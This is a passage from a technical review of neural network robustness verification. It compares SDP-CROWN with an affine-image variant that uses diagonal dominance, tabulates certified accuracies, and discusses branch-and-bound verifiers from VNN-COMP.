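SDP-CROWN needs a region for the values in each layer as well as for the inputs. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix produces a tilted ellipsoid, which the method encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This enclosure is reasonably tight if training has kept the Lipschitz constant small, but otherwise it can be much too large.

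Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape by leaving the weight matrix $W$ in the description of the region. They also let the slopes of the linear bound vary freely. The difficulty is that the multipliers must now satisfy a dense matrix condition, which in its simplest form is

$$\sigma I - W^\top \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, W \succeq 0.$$

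The earlier method guaranteed this by making $\sigma$ at least $\|W\|^2 \max_i \lambda_i$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. This bound can be larger than necessary. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and $\lambda = (1, 4)$, the method requires $\sigma \ge 16$, although $\sigma = 4$ is enough.

The new method uses diagonal dominance instead. A symmetric matrix is PSD if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In the example this gives $\sigma = 4$ exactly. The verifier can check this condition by adding entries, without computing eigenvalues, and can rescale the rows to make the condition less strict. As with the old formula, any multipliers that pass the test give a valid bound.

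| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 50.5% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| ConvLarge, colour | 72.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| CNN-small ADV, digits | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv, colour | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The improvement is largest on the last two networks, which were not trained to reduce the Lipschitz constant. The product of norms verified no images on either network. On CNN-A-Adv, the new method took about 25 seconds per image without branch-and-bound and 49 seconds with it.

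Chiu and colleagues report a lower attack limit for the MLP than the 2025 results, although they say they reused the earlier networks and settings, and the accuracies of SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN and the product of norms are unchanged. Their attack leaves at most 50.5% of the images robust, but BM-Full had verified 53%. If the images are the same 200, BM-Full certified at least five that have adversarial examples. A low-rank solver that stopped too early, without a safe dual bound, could produce such an error, but a mistake in one of the tables or an unreported change in the setup would also explain the discrepancy.

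The appendix extends the affine-image method to other norms, including separate intervals for each pixel, but the experiments use only the Euclidean norm. So there is still no direct comparison with LayerSDP or RLT-SDP on the problems they were designed for.

### The state of the competition

Bound propagation has done best in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that the 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, a method that splits the problem into cases. Their own method, part of that verifier, uses the constraints from each case to tighten the bounds on neurons throughout the network. In some tests it reduced the number of cases by 96%.

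Even linear programs are too slow for this search. Zhou and colleagues tried tightening the bounds with a commercial LP solver, which took 2.47 seconds per round even when stopped after ten iterations. Their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate. An SDP that takes minutes would have to remove very many cases to be worth solving.

Boyer and colleagues propose using their single program covering all rival classes inside branch-and-bound, where its tighter bounds should mean fewer cases to check. Each split also makes more neurons stable, so pruning would shrink the SDPs as the search goes deeper. They have not tested this, and their program takes more than half an hour per image on each of the three networks they tried.
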